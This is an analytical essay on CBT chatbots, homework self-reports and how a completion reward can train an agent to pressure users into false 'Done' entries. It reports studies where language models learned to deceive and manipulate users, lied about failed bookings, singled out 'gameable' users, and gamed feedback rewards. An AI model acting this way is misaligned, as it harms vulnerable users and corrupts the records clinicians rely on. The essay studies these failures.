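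All of this suggests that users will lie more to a chatbot. More encouraging is the research on disclosure, which deals with social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that will look good to whoever asks or reads them. Religious confession and psychoanalysis both developed ways to reduce this bias by hiding the listener's face. The priest sits behind a screen, and the analyst sits at the head of the couch, out of the patient's sight.

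*The influence of conversational agent embodiment and conversational relevance* (Schuetzler, Giboney and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 165 students at an American university. Each student answered questions about drinking, diet and exercise in a face-to-face interview, an online survey or a chat with a chatbot. Before the main questions, one version of the chatbot responded to what the student had just written. For example, if a student said they enjoyed hiking, it replied that it had wanted to try hiking for a while. The other version gave every student the same stock replies. Both versions then asked the main questions in the same way.

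| Average answer | Face to face | Online survey | Chatbot with stock replies | Chatbot with relevant replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks in a typical week | 3.7 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| Days drunk in the past month | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Days of exercise in the past week | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Students reported the least drinking in the face-to-face interview. The researchers had assigned students to the conditions at random, so those interviewed in person most likely underreported their drinking. The interviewer was a 34-year-old man in professional clothes, and the students' average age was just under 21, the legal drinking age in the United States. They may have been more guarded with him than with someone their own age.

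Students also admitted to less drinking when the chatbot's small talk was relevant. Schuetzler and colleagues conclude that a chatbot that converses better may get less accurate answers. The averages for the two chatbots support this, but students reported about as many days drunk to the chatbot with relevant replies as they did on the survey. Only the chatbot with stock replies differed clearly from every other condition. The researchers did not know how much the students really drank, and they acknowledge that some may have exaggerated.

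The exercise question is the closest of these to a homework report, and the answers hardly differed between conditions. That is mildly reassuring, but the groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a difference of half a day a week. The students also hadn't promised anyone that they would exercise, whereas a user who skips her breathing exercise has to tell the chatbot that assigned it.

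Schick (2022), in *Validity of Chatbot Use for Mental Health Assessment*, found no difference between people's answers to a chatbot and their answers to established questionnaires. In this laboratory experiment, 146 young adults, most of them students in Karlsruhe, answered questions about psychological distress and alcohol on paper, in a web form and through a chatbot, in varying order. The chatbot struck participants as more like a social partner than the other two, but they did not change their answers to look better.

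This is good evidence that adding a chat window does not necessarily distort answers. But each participant answered the same questions three times in about 45 minutes. Many could presumably remember and repeat their earlier answers, which would hide any difference between the formats. The questions were also about symptoms and drinking, not about whether participants had done something they had agreed to do.

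Disclosure studies often measure how much people write, not whether it is true. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which 22 adults talked to two identical chatbots. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. People wrote more to Sam, although most suspected that both were chatbots.

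The wider research is divided on whether people disclose more to software or to humans. *Talking Like a Human* (Kumar, 2025), a bachelor's thesis on mental-health chatbots, cites a survey of research in reporting that people usually disclose more to conversational software. Guy Laban, one of the researchers behind the experiment with Sam, told Dolan that in his earlier work people had disclosed more to a human at a first meeting. Both findings could be correct if people find it easier to confess to software but have more to say to a person. For homework reports, willingness to admit a skipped exercise matters more than how much someone says.

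### Human-like cues

Many chatbots have a name, a face, a warm tone or replies that refer to what the user has just written. Results are mixed on whether these features make users more honest.

Human-like cues sometimes reduce dishonesty in honesty games and consumer studies. Kim and colleagues found that human-like features reduced unethical behaviour towards AI agents. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites studies in which people cheated less in front of a robot or digital avatar than they did alone, provided that it signalled awareness of the situation, even if it could not intervene. *Unethical consumer behavior following artificial intelligence agent encounters* reports, from one field study and four scenario experiments, that people behaved less ethically towards an AI agent presented as a servant than towards one presented as a partner, because they found it easier to excuse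 themselves in advance.

The recorded voice in Zurich and the signals of agency from Biener and Waeber's chatbot made no such difference.

When the truth is embarrassing, human-like cues can make people less candid. Schuetzler and colleagues cite earlier work in which people gave more socially desirable answers to a survey that showed a face than to one with text alone. Their own animated face had no significant effect, perhaps because it played in a loop and did not react to anything, but relevant replies reduced what students admitted. Of the five studies of human-like conversation that Kumar summarises, two found that people disclosed more (on shopping and academic services), two found that they disclosed less (on alcohol and personal finance), and one on course evaluations found no effect. Kumar's own experiment, with 30 people who only imagined how they would respond, found no significant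 effects.

Much of this disagreement makes sense if human-like cues make people more uncomfortable both with lying and with admitting something embarrassing. In a coin-toss game the truth is not embarrassing, so such a cue can only make lying harder, whereas in an interview about drinking it also makes the truth harder to tell. A warm, attentive CBT chatbot may make a user who has skipped an exercise feel worse about both deceiving it and disappointing it, and none of these experiments shows which feeling would be stronger.

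The technology has also changed. The Zurich students heard a recording, and Schuetzler and colleagues' chatbot matched keywords to prepared replies. A chatbot built on a current language model can mention the argument a user had with a sister last Tuesday and ask how the breathing exercise went afterwards. If relevant replies were enough to make students more guarded in 2018, the effect could be larger now. It could also be smaller, if users have become so used to talking to software that they no longer feel a need to impress it.

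### Why the results do not simply transfer to homework

In most honesty games, people earn money by lying. A user who logs an exercise she didn't do usually gets only praise, another day on a streak or an end to the reminders, which may tempt her less than money would. But when a lie earns money, somebody obviously loses it, while falsely logging an exercise seems to harm nobody. The Zurich rates of 8% and 23% are therefore poor estimates of how often users falsely report homework, and they could be too high or too low.

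A user may see a skipped exercise as a personal failing, whereas losing a coin toss is just bad luck. Users could then be more likely to lie to a human than to a chatbot, because the truth would be harder to admit to a person. Most clients in Blanchard and Farber's survey admitted to having lied to their therapist about the therapy itself, so human contact does not guarantee honesty.

The coin-toss game also let people lie a little. Students who wanted to earn more could claim six or seven wins instead of ten, and even on the online form only about 7% of students in the first round claimed all ten. A homework button offers only "Done" and "Not this time". Someone who is uncomfortable with an outright lie can still take three deep breaths and tap "Done", which is performative completion. A chatbot that discouraged outright lies might therefore get more token exercises without increasing real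 practice.

Finally, most of these experiments took a single session, and the participants had little reason to care about the chatbot or the experimenter afterwards. A user may talk to a CBT chatbot every day for weeks. She may grow fond of it, or she may start dismissing its morning question with whichever button is quickest.

### Why a user might log an exercise she skipped

A user might log an exercise she has not done to please a chatbot that has been kind to her, just as some therapy clients, as Dobson noted, want to please their therapist. The evidence for this is indirect. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, studied whether people obey a pointless rule more readily when a person sets it. They gave each of 977 Americans 20 ten-cent coins on a screen. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a button to keep the rest. The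 rule was to wait for a sign to change before pressing the button, which cost $1.20, and nobody enforced it.

Of the participants who read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3% followed it, compared with 63.9% when the rule came from another person. People who felt closer to the rule setter, whether human or AI, were more inclined to follow the rule when they believed that others followed it or approved of it. These results suggest that some people will follow an AI's instruction even when it costs them money.

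But obeying an instruction is different from lying about having obeyed it. A user who feels bound by the chatbot's request may do the exercise. If she skips it anyway, she might lie, because she has something to hide from an agent whose opinion matters to her. Suri and colleagues' participants had no conversation with ChatGPT and nothing to report to it afterwards, so the experiment does not test whether people who feel bound would lie to a chatbot.

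Guilt could make a user more or less honest. She may feel guilty about skipping the exercise and tap "Done" to avoid facing it, or she may expect to feel guilty about lying and tell the truth. If people feel less guilty about lying to software, as Kim and colleagues' work suggests, but just as guilty about skipping the exercise, false reports become more likely. This is an inference from consumer research, not a finding about therapy, where a user may feel that she has let herself down whether a person or a chatbot is asking.

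A streak gives the user a reason to lie even if she has no wish to impress the chatbot. After 40 evenings, answering "Not this time" may reset the counter to zero, and a false tap would prevent that. The longer the streak, the more she stands to lose by telling the truth, whereas in the Zurich game each falsely reported toss paid the same two francs. She might also find the lie easy to justify, since she did practise on the other evenings and may plan to make up for the missed one. None of the honesty experiments offered participants a streak, so they provide no direct evidence for this motive.

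Some users may lie just to stop the messages, without feeling ashamed or wanting praise. If "Done" ends the conversation and "Not this time" brings two more questions, a user getting ready for work can save half a minute by falsely choosing "Done". Chatting was a burden even for Schick's laboratory participants, who needed more time and effort to answer through the chatbot than on paper or in a web form. Schick did not give them a quick false answer that would end the conversation, so it is a guess, though a reasonable one, that this burden leads to false reports.

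The last motive arises when a clinician reads the log. The user may want to look like a good patient, or may worry that her therapist will ask about an exercise she claimed to have done. Schick's experiment partly tests this. Half the participants learned that researchers would review their answers immediately and might follow up, and the other half learned that nobody would review them immediately. The two groups' answers did not differ in social desirability. But the participants were healthy young adults whose answers went to strangers, and a patient may care much more about what her own therapist thinks.

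The Zurich experiment suggests that people may be influenced less by someone who will read their report later than by someone who is there when they make it. A human experimenter handled every student's payment, but students still lied more when they typed their results into a form. The pain patients who filled in false times on paper diaries also knew that researchers would collect the cards. A user who taps "Done" on Monday for an exercise she skipped may give little thought to the therapist who will open the log on Friday. By then, she may find it easier to stand by the entry than to explain it.

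## How rewarding reported completion leads an agent to elicit false reports

A chatbot's messages can change how often users practise and how often they log exercises they skipped. A reward for reported completion rises when users do either more often, so an agent trained on it may learn to send messages that mostly produce false reports.

A chatbot could follow up on the evening breathing exercise in two styles. In the gentle style, it asks once, in the morning, whether the user found time for the exercise. In the pressing style, it reminds her three times in the evening, mentions her streak, and says it was really hoping she would manage it this time. The figures for both styles are invented, because no study appears to have measured them.

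### Two ways to fill a log

Let *p* be the chance that the user does the exercise on a given evening, and *f* the chance that she logs it as done when she has skipped it. To keep the model simple, assume that she always logs an exercise she has done and never misremembers, so every wrong entry is a false report. Reported completion, *r*, then consists of the exercises she did plus the skipped ones she logged anyway:

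*r* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*

With gentle messages, *p* is .40 and *f* is .10, so *r* is .40 + .60 × .10 = .46. With pressing messages, *p* is .38 and *f* is .45, so *r* is .38 + .62 × .45, or about .66.

| Out of 100 evenings | Gentle messages | Pressing messages |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises done | 40 | 38 |
| Skipped exercises logged as done | 6 | 28 |
| "Done" entries in the log | 46 | 66 |
| Share of those entries that are false | 13% | 42% |

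An agent that earns one point per "done" entry gets 66 points for sending pressing messages and 46 for sending gentle ones, so it will learn to send pressing messages even though the user then practises slightly less. This small drop in practice is an assumption, but it is believable because the user can stop the reminders either by breathing slowly for five minutes or by tapping a button, and tapping is quicker.

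Under this formula, *r* rises by (1 − *f*) points when *p* rises by one percentage point, because some of the new exercises replace false reports that were already in the log. When *f* rises by one point, *r* rises by (1 − *p*) points, because only someone who skipped the exercise can falsely report it. With gentle messages, an extra point of practice raises *r* by 0.9 points, and an extra point of false reporting raises it by 0.6.

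At the start, a point of practice therefore raises the reward more than a point of false reporting. Pressing messages still raise it more overall because they move *f* by 35 points and *p* by only two. Once the user receives them, a point of practice is worth 0.55 and a point of false reporting 0.62. False reporting is worth more per point whenever *f* is larger than *p*, so an agent that has already produced many false reports has more to gain from eliciting others than from getting the user to do the breathing exercise.

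The agent also gains the most reward from false reports by users who practise least. A one-point increase in *f* adds 0.9 points to reported completion for a user who practises one evening in ten, but only 0.1 points for one who practises nine in ten.

### What makes a user tap "Done"

The value of *f* depends on the situation as well as on the user's character. A simple way to describe the choice is that a user who has skipped the exercise claims it falsely when

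*B* > *L* + *qC*

Here *B* is the gain from being believed, which includes praise, a preserved streak, an end to the reminders and not having to admit the truth. *L* is the discomfort of lying, *q* the chance of getting caught and *C* the loss if that happens. If the chatbot checks nothing, *q* is close to zero and only the discomfort of lying deters the user.

Suppose *L* is spread evenly between 0 and 10 across skipped evenings, depending on the user and her mood. If gentle messages make *B* equal to 1, users will lie on the 10% of skipped evenings when *L* is below 1. If pressing messages raise *B* to 4.5, users will lie on 45% of them. These are the two values of *f* in the running example.

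Messages that press the user could also raise *L*. If *B* and *L* rose equally, *f* would not change, and the honesty experiments do not show which rises more. People who are late for work don't weigh these quantities precisely, but the inequality does identify what a message would have to change to elicit more false reports.

### How a bandit algorithm arrives at pressing messages

A bandit algorithm is a simple form of reinforcement learning that tries several options and repeats those that score well. It is named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler facing several machines must also find out which one pays best.

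For each style of message, the program stores the average reward so far and the number of times it has sent that style. Each evening it picks a style, and the next morning it receives 1 for "Done" and 0 for anything else. It then updates the average for the style it used:

new average = old average + (reward − old average) ÷ number of times used

If pressing messages have earned six points in nine evenings, their average is .67. A "Done" after the tenth raises it to .70.

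Suppose the program begins by sending each style to 100 users. On average, the gentle messages would produce about 46 "done" entries and the pressing ones 66, and the pressing messages would have the higher average more than 99% of the time. After that, on nine evenings out of ten, the program sends whichever style has the higher average. On the tenth, it picks one at random, in case the early results were misleading.

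Over the next 1,000 evenings, the program would send about 950 pressing messages and 50 gentle ones. Users would log about 649 exercises and do 381 of them. If it sent only gentle messages, they would log 460 and do 400. The program would therefore earn 189 more points with the mostly pressing messages, even though users would do 19 fewer exercises.

The agent stores only two averages and two counts. It doesn't record whether the user breathed slowly or what she believed when she tapped, so it has never represented a lie. Developers who read all of its code would find no instruction to deceive anybody.

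They would also have trouble noticing the harm. A hundred evenings with each style are enough to show the rise in logged exercises, but a standard statistical test would need roughly 9,000 with each to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in practice from 40% to 38%, even if a sensor detected practice perfectly.

Many products use a contextual bandit, which also uses data about each user to choose messages. Suppose that pressing messages have the same effects on everyone, lowering *p* by two points and raising *f* from .10 to .45. They raise reported completion from 91% to 93% for a user who practises nine evenings in ten, and from 19% to 49% for a user who practises one evening in ten. If the developers subtract a small penalty for each pressing message to avoid annoying people, say .05 points, the program will send pressing messages only to the second user. She may be the more depressed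 of the two, and so find five minutes of breathing harder.

### Users who stop answering or leave

Some embarrassed users will ignore the question rather than lie or admit they skipped the exercise. A simple completion reward gives both silence and "Not this time" a 0, so the agent loses nothing when pressure turns an honest "no" into silence. It does lose a point when someone who would have tapped "Done" stops answering.

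The reward can even rise when users stop answering, if developers calculate reported completion only from the questions that users answered. With pressing messages, about 34 of every 100 evenings end in "Not this time". If users stayed silent on half of those evenings, the log would contain 66 "done" entries out of 83 answers, and reported completion would rise from 66% to about 80%.

When a user deletes the app, the agent loses the rewards for everything she would have logged later. An agent that adds up rewards over time accounts for this loss, but a bandit ignores it because it counts only tomorrow's entry. Suppose that 2% of users leave after each evening of gentle messages. The average user stays for 50 evenings and logs 23 exercises. If pressing messages doubled the rate to 4%, she would stay for 25 evenings and log about 16, so the agent would get more reward over time by sending gentle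 messages.

Smaller losses would not have this effect. If pressing messages raised the rate only to 2.5%, the average user would stay for 40 evenings and log 26 exercises. The agent would choose to send them, although the user would practise 15 times in all instead of 20.

*Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that helps people persist with tiresome tasks such as physiotherapy. The agent can make the task feel less burdensome or help the person give more weight to the future. It earns a reward when the person reaches the goal, and it loses reward when the person gives up and each time it intervenes. These penalties would limit how much a chatbot pressures its users. But Nofshin and colleagues assume that the agent can observe whether the person did the exercise. An agent that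 can observe only the tap reporting an exercise as done might learn to apply just enough pressure to get false reports without driving people away.

### Messages that bring in a "Done"

Pressure can take many forms, and some of them look like ordinary friendliness or good design.

| Route | What the chatbot might do | Why false reports become more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Leading question | Ask "You did your breathing last night, didn't you?" | An honest "no" contradicts the chatbot. |
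| Repeated reminders | Send three messages in the evening and another at breakfast | Only "Done" stops them. |
| Streak loss | Warn that 40 days are about to disappear | The truth costs more the longer the streak. |
| Expressed disappointment | Write that it was really hoping she would manage it | Admitting the truth becomes more embarrassing. |
| One-tap "Done" | Close the conversation after "Done" but ask two questions after "Not this time" | The false answer saves time. |
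| Praise without questions | Reply "Amazing, well done!" to every claim | The user gets the praise without having to invent any details. |

Designers call features that steer people into choices they did not intend "dark patterns". *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to text written by language models. Its categories, which cover chatbots in general, include output that steers users towards particular choices and output that draws them into prolonged or unintended interaction. In a CBT chatbot, a leading question about homework would fit the first category and a stream of reminders the second.

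Most of these features also have legitimate uses. A reminder helps someone who forgot, and a one-tap answer saves a tired user some typing. But an agent that adjusts these features to maximise "done" entries will keep whichever version produces the most, even if some are false.

A chatbot built on a language model composes its own messages, whereas a bandit can choose only from prewritten ones. Training the chatbot on a completion reward could therefore lead it to pressure users in ways its developers never considered.

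### Language models trained on user feedback

In the best-known experiments on this problem, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards, to please simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one setting, users sought therapy-like advice about problems such as gambling or drinking. In the others, they wanted to book a ticket, asked whether to try something harmful, or raised a political question.

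A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the model to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth, then collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the cycle. The procedure resembles the bandit's, except that each round changes the model's whole way of writing.

The model's replies were almost all harmless at first, but it learned harmful ones within a few rounds. When a booking failed, it told users that it had succeeded, because they could not see the error and gave low ratings when told about one. In the therapy setting, it encouraged a pharmacist with a lottery habit to take medicine from work and sell it, describing this as a temporary loan.

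Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win a high rating from them. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them from background notes and treated the other 98% appropriately. In another version, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the model learned to tell them apart by it. When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to work out during the conversation which kind each user was. In that version, 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with the others.

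This is the language-model equivalent of a contextual bandit that pressures only users who rarely practise. An average over all users could look fine even if a small group received very different messages.

The remedies only partly worked. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data had little effect, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the trained model from lying about success, but the model then steered people away from booking at all. Similarly, a CBT chatbot whose developers banned expressions of disappointment might use leading questions instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change, so they may not reveal the problem.

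When the model was allowed to write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its output, but a developer who read what a CBT agent wrote before replying might find only talk of encouragement.

These experiments used only simulated users, which the researchers set up to reward bad advice, so the results show what training can do when such users exist, but not how common they are. *PRISM-X (2026)* compared simulated users with human ones and found that the humans were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while the simulated users were more sycophantic than the models and became increasingly so as the conversation went on. An agent trained on simulated patients could therefore be learning from patients who are unrealistically eager to please.

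El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar pattern in newer small models trained to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The increases were often small in absolute terms. After one form of training, the share of Llama's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. (The paper's abstract reports this as a 14% rise alongside a 6.3% gain in sales, but the 6.3% comes from a different form of training.) Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell. When El and Zou showed pairs of sales pitches to real people, they chose the trained model's pitch 56% of the time, so what the model learned from simulated customers also worked on people.

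In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a chatbot partly to earn the heart emoji that real users can attach to a reply. They kept the rewards for helpfulness and safety and added the heart reward, with a low weight in one version and a high weight in another. They compared both versions with the original in a live test with at least a million prompts for each.

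The low weight increased hearts by 9.7% and the high weight by 28%. Hearts are rare, so even the 28% increase was only a rise from about 10 to 13 per 10,000 replies. According to the paper's introduction, helpfulness held up, but in its results the helpfulness score fell by 4% at the low weight and 16% at the high one.

The chatbot also began saying goodbye too often. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. Training therefore favored the word, although it accompanied users' satisfaction without causing it. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the original to 2.8% with the high weight, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to someone who was still typing.

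Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A chatbot that congratulates a user and says goodbye gives her no chance to mention that she skipped the exercise. Han and colleagues counted general closing offers such as "How can I help you further?", not questions about homework. Still, asking fewer follow-up questions is the only route in the table with evidence from real users.

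In all of these experiments, the reward was a rating or a choice. No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on users' claims about their own behaviour and then checked whether those claims were true.

### Why an agent may accept a doubtful "Done"

Suppose a user writes late on Tuesday that she has just woken up on the sofa and is going straight to bed. On Wednesday morning she taps "Done" for Tuesday's breathing exercise. A chatbot with access to both her message and the log could gently ask about the exercise, but many would just congratulate her.

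Training a model to sound warm may make this more likely. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote replies from real conversations in a warmer style, kept the content the same, and trained five language models on them. They then asked the original and warmer models factual questions, including medical ones.

The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap was 11 points when the user's message included a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and 12.1 points when the message also expressed an emotion. Sadness widened the gap more than anger or happiness did, which matters for a CBT chatbot because many of its users will be sad. As a control, the researchers trained some of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. These versions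 did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining alone probably didn't cause the errors.

Many developers of small apps give a model written instructions to be kind instead of retraining it. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, tested such instructions on two models. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after retraining. But when the messages contained false beliefs, errors still rose by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in the other.

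These questions had known answers, whereas only the user knows whether she did her breathing exercise on Tuesday. Still, it is reasonable to infer that a model more inclined to agree about London would also be more inclined to accept her "Done". Believing her is also often right, because most claims may be true and a therapist who questioned every one would soon lose the client's trust.

Even without extra warmth, language models tend to approve of what people tell them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence (2025)* reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when users mentioned deceiving someone. Users also trusted the sycophantic models more. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being (2026)* argues that rewarding affirmation in training leads models to confuse emotional support with endorsement.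 A chatbot that separated the two could comfort a user about a bad night without recording that she had practised.

A completion reward would also teach the agent to stop asking users how an exercise went, because some would admit they had skipped it. If the chatbot that presses users asked all of them, and one in ten of the false claimants admitted to skipping the exercise, the log would lose about three of its 66 "done" entries.

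### Product tests and insurance payments

A company can get this result without a learning agent if it shows gentle messages to half its users and pressing messages to the other half, then releases whichever version gets more exercises logged. Its staff would be doing by hand what the bandit does. Han and colleagues similarly suggest using their heart predictor, alongside other checks, to decide which versions of the chatbot to release. Across ten versions, its scores had a correlation of .95 with the change in hearts.

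An insurer that paid for each day of logged data could add to the pressure. American billing rules are similar to this, with important differences. Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, has billing codes for "remote therapeutic monitoring", in which a clinician follows a patient's treatment through a device or software. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, defines a new code for 2026 as supplying a device that monitors breathing on 2 to 15 days in a 30-day period. The law firm Foley & Lardner lists separate codes for 2 to 15 days and 16 to 30 days of musculoskeletal monitoring, and a device code for CBT. According to the software company Topflight Apps, the 2026 final rule includes a 2-to-15-day code for CBT.

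Payment under such codes depends on reaching a threshold number of days, so a clinic would have most reason to press a patient who had sent data on one day, or on 15, and little reason to press one who had sent data on 20. The clinic may also earn little or nothing from these codes. CalTRC's *RPM RTM PFS Update Dec 2025* (2024) lists the older CBT device code as having no national Medicare payment, with prices set by the contractors who process claims.

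mTelehealth's *RTM Coding Reference Guide* (2024) counts "subjective inputs reported by a patient" as data, alongside data from devices. The wording doesn't require the patient to have completed an exercise, so "Not this time" presumably counts too. Payment for such data would therefore reward getting any answer. It would lead to false reports mainly if a clinic found it easier to get answers by making "Done" quick and pleasant than by making "Not this time" less embarrassing.

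### When pressure increases real practice

However, people often need prompting. A user who would have skipped the exercise after one question might do it after three reminders and be glad later. In the coin experiment with rules set by ChatGPT, nearly two-thirds of participants followed an instruction that cost them money, so people sometimes do what software tells them rather than just pretending to. But adding an alarm to paper pain diaries did not improve compliance enough to satisfy the researchers who tested it.

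If pressing messages raised practice from 40% to 50% of evenings and *f* still rose to .45, users would do ten more exercises in every 100 evenings. The log would show about 72 exercises as "done", and 31% of those entries would be false. Someone who cared only about practice would accept this if the additional exercises were genuine, and not just three quick breaths taken so the user could mark the exercise as done.

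Over a longer period, total practice also depends on how many users leave. Pressing messages increase it only if they raise *p* by a larger proportion than they raise the rate of leaving. If that rate rose by a quarter, from 2% to 2.5% an evening, practice would have to rise by more than a quarter, from 40% to above 50% of evenings. Even then, the additional practice would have to outweigh the harm that false entries do to the user's care.

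The agent will choose pressing messages under a much weaker condition. With *f* at .45, they score higher than the .46 for gentle messages as long as users still practise on more than about 2% of evenings. The agent would therefore send them whether they raised practice to 50% or cut it to 3%, so its choice is almost no evidence that they help anyone practise.

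## What false logs do to the agent's learning and to the user's care

Suppose a user skips her breathing exercise on Tuesday but taps "Done" on Wednesday morning. The software may use that entry to time her next reminder, set the length of her next exercise and write a summary for her therapist.

### What the software does with the entry

An agent credits each "Done" to whatever it did beforehand, so false entries can distort even choices that have nothing to do with pressure. For example, an agent may be choosing between a reminder at eight o'clock and one at ten. After the earlier reminder, the user practises on 50% of evenings and falsely logs 10% of the evenings she skips, so the log shows 55% completion. By ten she is half asleep, and she practises on only 40% of evenings but falsely logs 30% of the others, so the log shows 58%. The agent will choose ten o'clock, although she practises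 more when reminded at eight.

A chatbot might also lengthen the exercise from five minutes to ten after three "Done" entries in a row. In the running example, 100 evenings of gentle messages produce 40 real exercises and 6 false entries, and 100 evenings of pressing messages produce 38 real exercises and 28 false entries. If each evening is independent of the last, the chance that any three evenings in a row all produce "Done" entries is 10% under gentle messages and 29% under pressing ones. All three entries would be real in about two-thirds of those runs under gentle messages, but in only 19% under pressing ones. In another 8% of the runs under pressing messages, all three entries would be false, and the chatbot would raise the exercise to ten minutes for a user who had not practised on any of those evenings.

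Moving on too early could do more harm in exposure exercises. If a man is too frightened to ride the bus for one stop but logs the ride as done, the chatbot may assign three stops next. He will probably avoid that too, and then he will have another failure to hide.

In some online treatments, a person reviews each report before the user moves on. *The effects of component‐specific treatment compliance in individually tailored internet‐based treatment* (Kraepelien, Blom and colleagues, 2019) describes a Swedish programme for depression in which participants sent a homework report at the end of each module. A therapist gave feedback before the next module opened, and could notice an empty or puzzling answer. Therapists also texted or phoned anyone who had been inactive for a week. A chatbot with the same rule would not contact a user who tapped "Done" every morning without doing the exercise,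 because she would look active.

The false entry also gives the chatbot no reason to ask why the user skipped the exercise. *The Importance of Practicing at Home During and Following Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Klein, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) lists common reasons for neglecting homework, including lack of time, low motivation, not fully understanding the task and emotional avoidance. If the user had said they hadn't done the exercise, the chatbot could have found out which of these applied and adapted the exercise.

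Human therapists do not always explore these obstacles either. Haller and Watzke (2020), in *The Role of Homework Engagement, Homework-Related Therapist Behaviors*, had raters score recordings of telephone CBT with 22 depressed patients. On a scale from 0 to 4, therapists averaged 3.0 for explaining why the homework mattered but only 1.5 for discussing what might make it difficult. More support with homework was associated with more engagement, though the study could not show which caused which. The raters had to judge engagement from what patients said on the phone, so a convincing false report would have counted as engagement.

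The evidence is mixed on whether asking about past homework gets people to do more of it. Haller and Watzke describe two studies of face-to-face therapy for depression with conflicting results. One linked compliance to how therapists reviewed the previous assignment, and the other linked engagement to how they set the next one.

### How false entries dilute the benefit of practice

Developers may also use the log to find out whether an exercise works. Apply the proportions from the running example to 100 users instead of 100 evenings, and suppose each user either practises throughout or not at all. Those who practise improve by 6 points on a symptom scale and the others by 2, so the true benefit is 4 points. Suppose also that everyone who practises logs it, and that false reporters improve by 2 points, like the other users who skipped the exercise. The apparent benefit is then

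4 × the share of "done" entries that are real

| | Gentle messages | Pressing messages |
|---|---|---|
| Users who practised and logged it | 40 | 38 |
| Users who logged it without practising | 6 | 28 |
| Average improvement of users who logged it | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Average improvement of users who did not | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Apparent benefit | 3.5 | 2.3 |

Users who falsely report practising lower the average of the group that claims to have practised. Under pressing messages, the exercise appears to give a benefit of 2.3 points instead of 4, and researchers would need roughly three times as many users to detect the smaller benefit.

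Comparing the two versions of the chatbot would mislead developers even more. Average improvement across all 100 users is 3.6 points with gentle messages and 3.5 with pressing ones. The developers would see logged practice rise from 46% to 66% while improvement fell slightly, and could reasonably conclude that breathing exercises do nothing.

Users who practise but forget to log it also reduce the apparent benefit, because they raise the average of the group that seems not to have practised. If one in ten did so under gentle messages, the apparent benefit would fall from 3.5 points to 3.2.

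The calculation depends most on the assumption that false reporters improve no more than other people who skip the exercise. A user who feels better may be more likely to claim she practised, perhaps because she assumes she must have. Suppose that under pressing messages, the 28 false reporters improved by 4 points and the 34 users who skipped the exercise without claiming to have done it improved by about 0.4, so that the average for everyone who skipped stayed at 2. The apparent benefit would then be 4.8 points, more than the true benefit.

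This bias could even make a useless exercise look effective. If those who practised also improved by only 2 points, the log would still show a benefit of 2.5 points. An exercise that truly adds 4 points would show almost the same benefit, 2.3 points, if lying were unrelated to mood, so the developers could not tell the two situations apart from the log.

### Do better records show a stronger link with recovery?

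If inaccurate reports only weakened the measured link between homework and recovery, studies with more accurate records should find a stronger link. In the meta-analysis *Homework assignments in cognitive and behavioral therapy*, objective measures of compliance correlated more strongly with outcome than client and therapist ratings did. But a later meta-analysis, *The Relationship Between Homework Compliance and Therapy Outcomes*, found the opposite.

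| Source of the compliance data | Studies | Average correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Client and therapist ratings combined | 2 | .35 |
| Client ratings | 2 | .32 |
| Therapist ratings | 9 | .24 |
| Objective measures | 7 | .16 |

According to its results section, only the difference between .35 and .16 was statistically significant. (The abstract adds that combined ratings also gave a stronger link than therapist ratings alone, which the results section contradicts.)

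"Objective" meant an electronic record of homework in the earlier meta-analysis and a count of submitted assignments in the later one. A client can fill in a week of worksheets in the waiting room, and a careless thought record counts as much as a careful one. The earlier result therefore fits dilution better, but the studies with electronic records may also have differed in their patients or exercises.

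Homework ratings made once, at the end of treatment, correlated at .36 with outcome, compared with .19 for ratings made along the way. This fits the other bias, in which people who are doing well get higher ratings for homework, because by the end everyone knows how the therapy has gone. But the result is barely separate evidence from the .35 for combined ratings, because one study of 521 depressed patients used combined ratings collected at the end and so contributes to both figures.

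Dilution alone could produce differences as large as those in the table. If actual practice correlated at .26 with improvement, logged practice in the running example would correlate with improvement at about .23 under gentle messages and .15 under pressing ones. Both biases could occur in the same study and partly cancel out.

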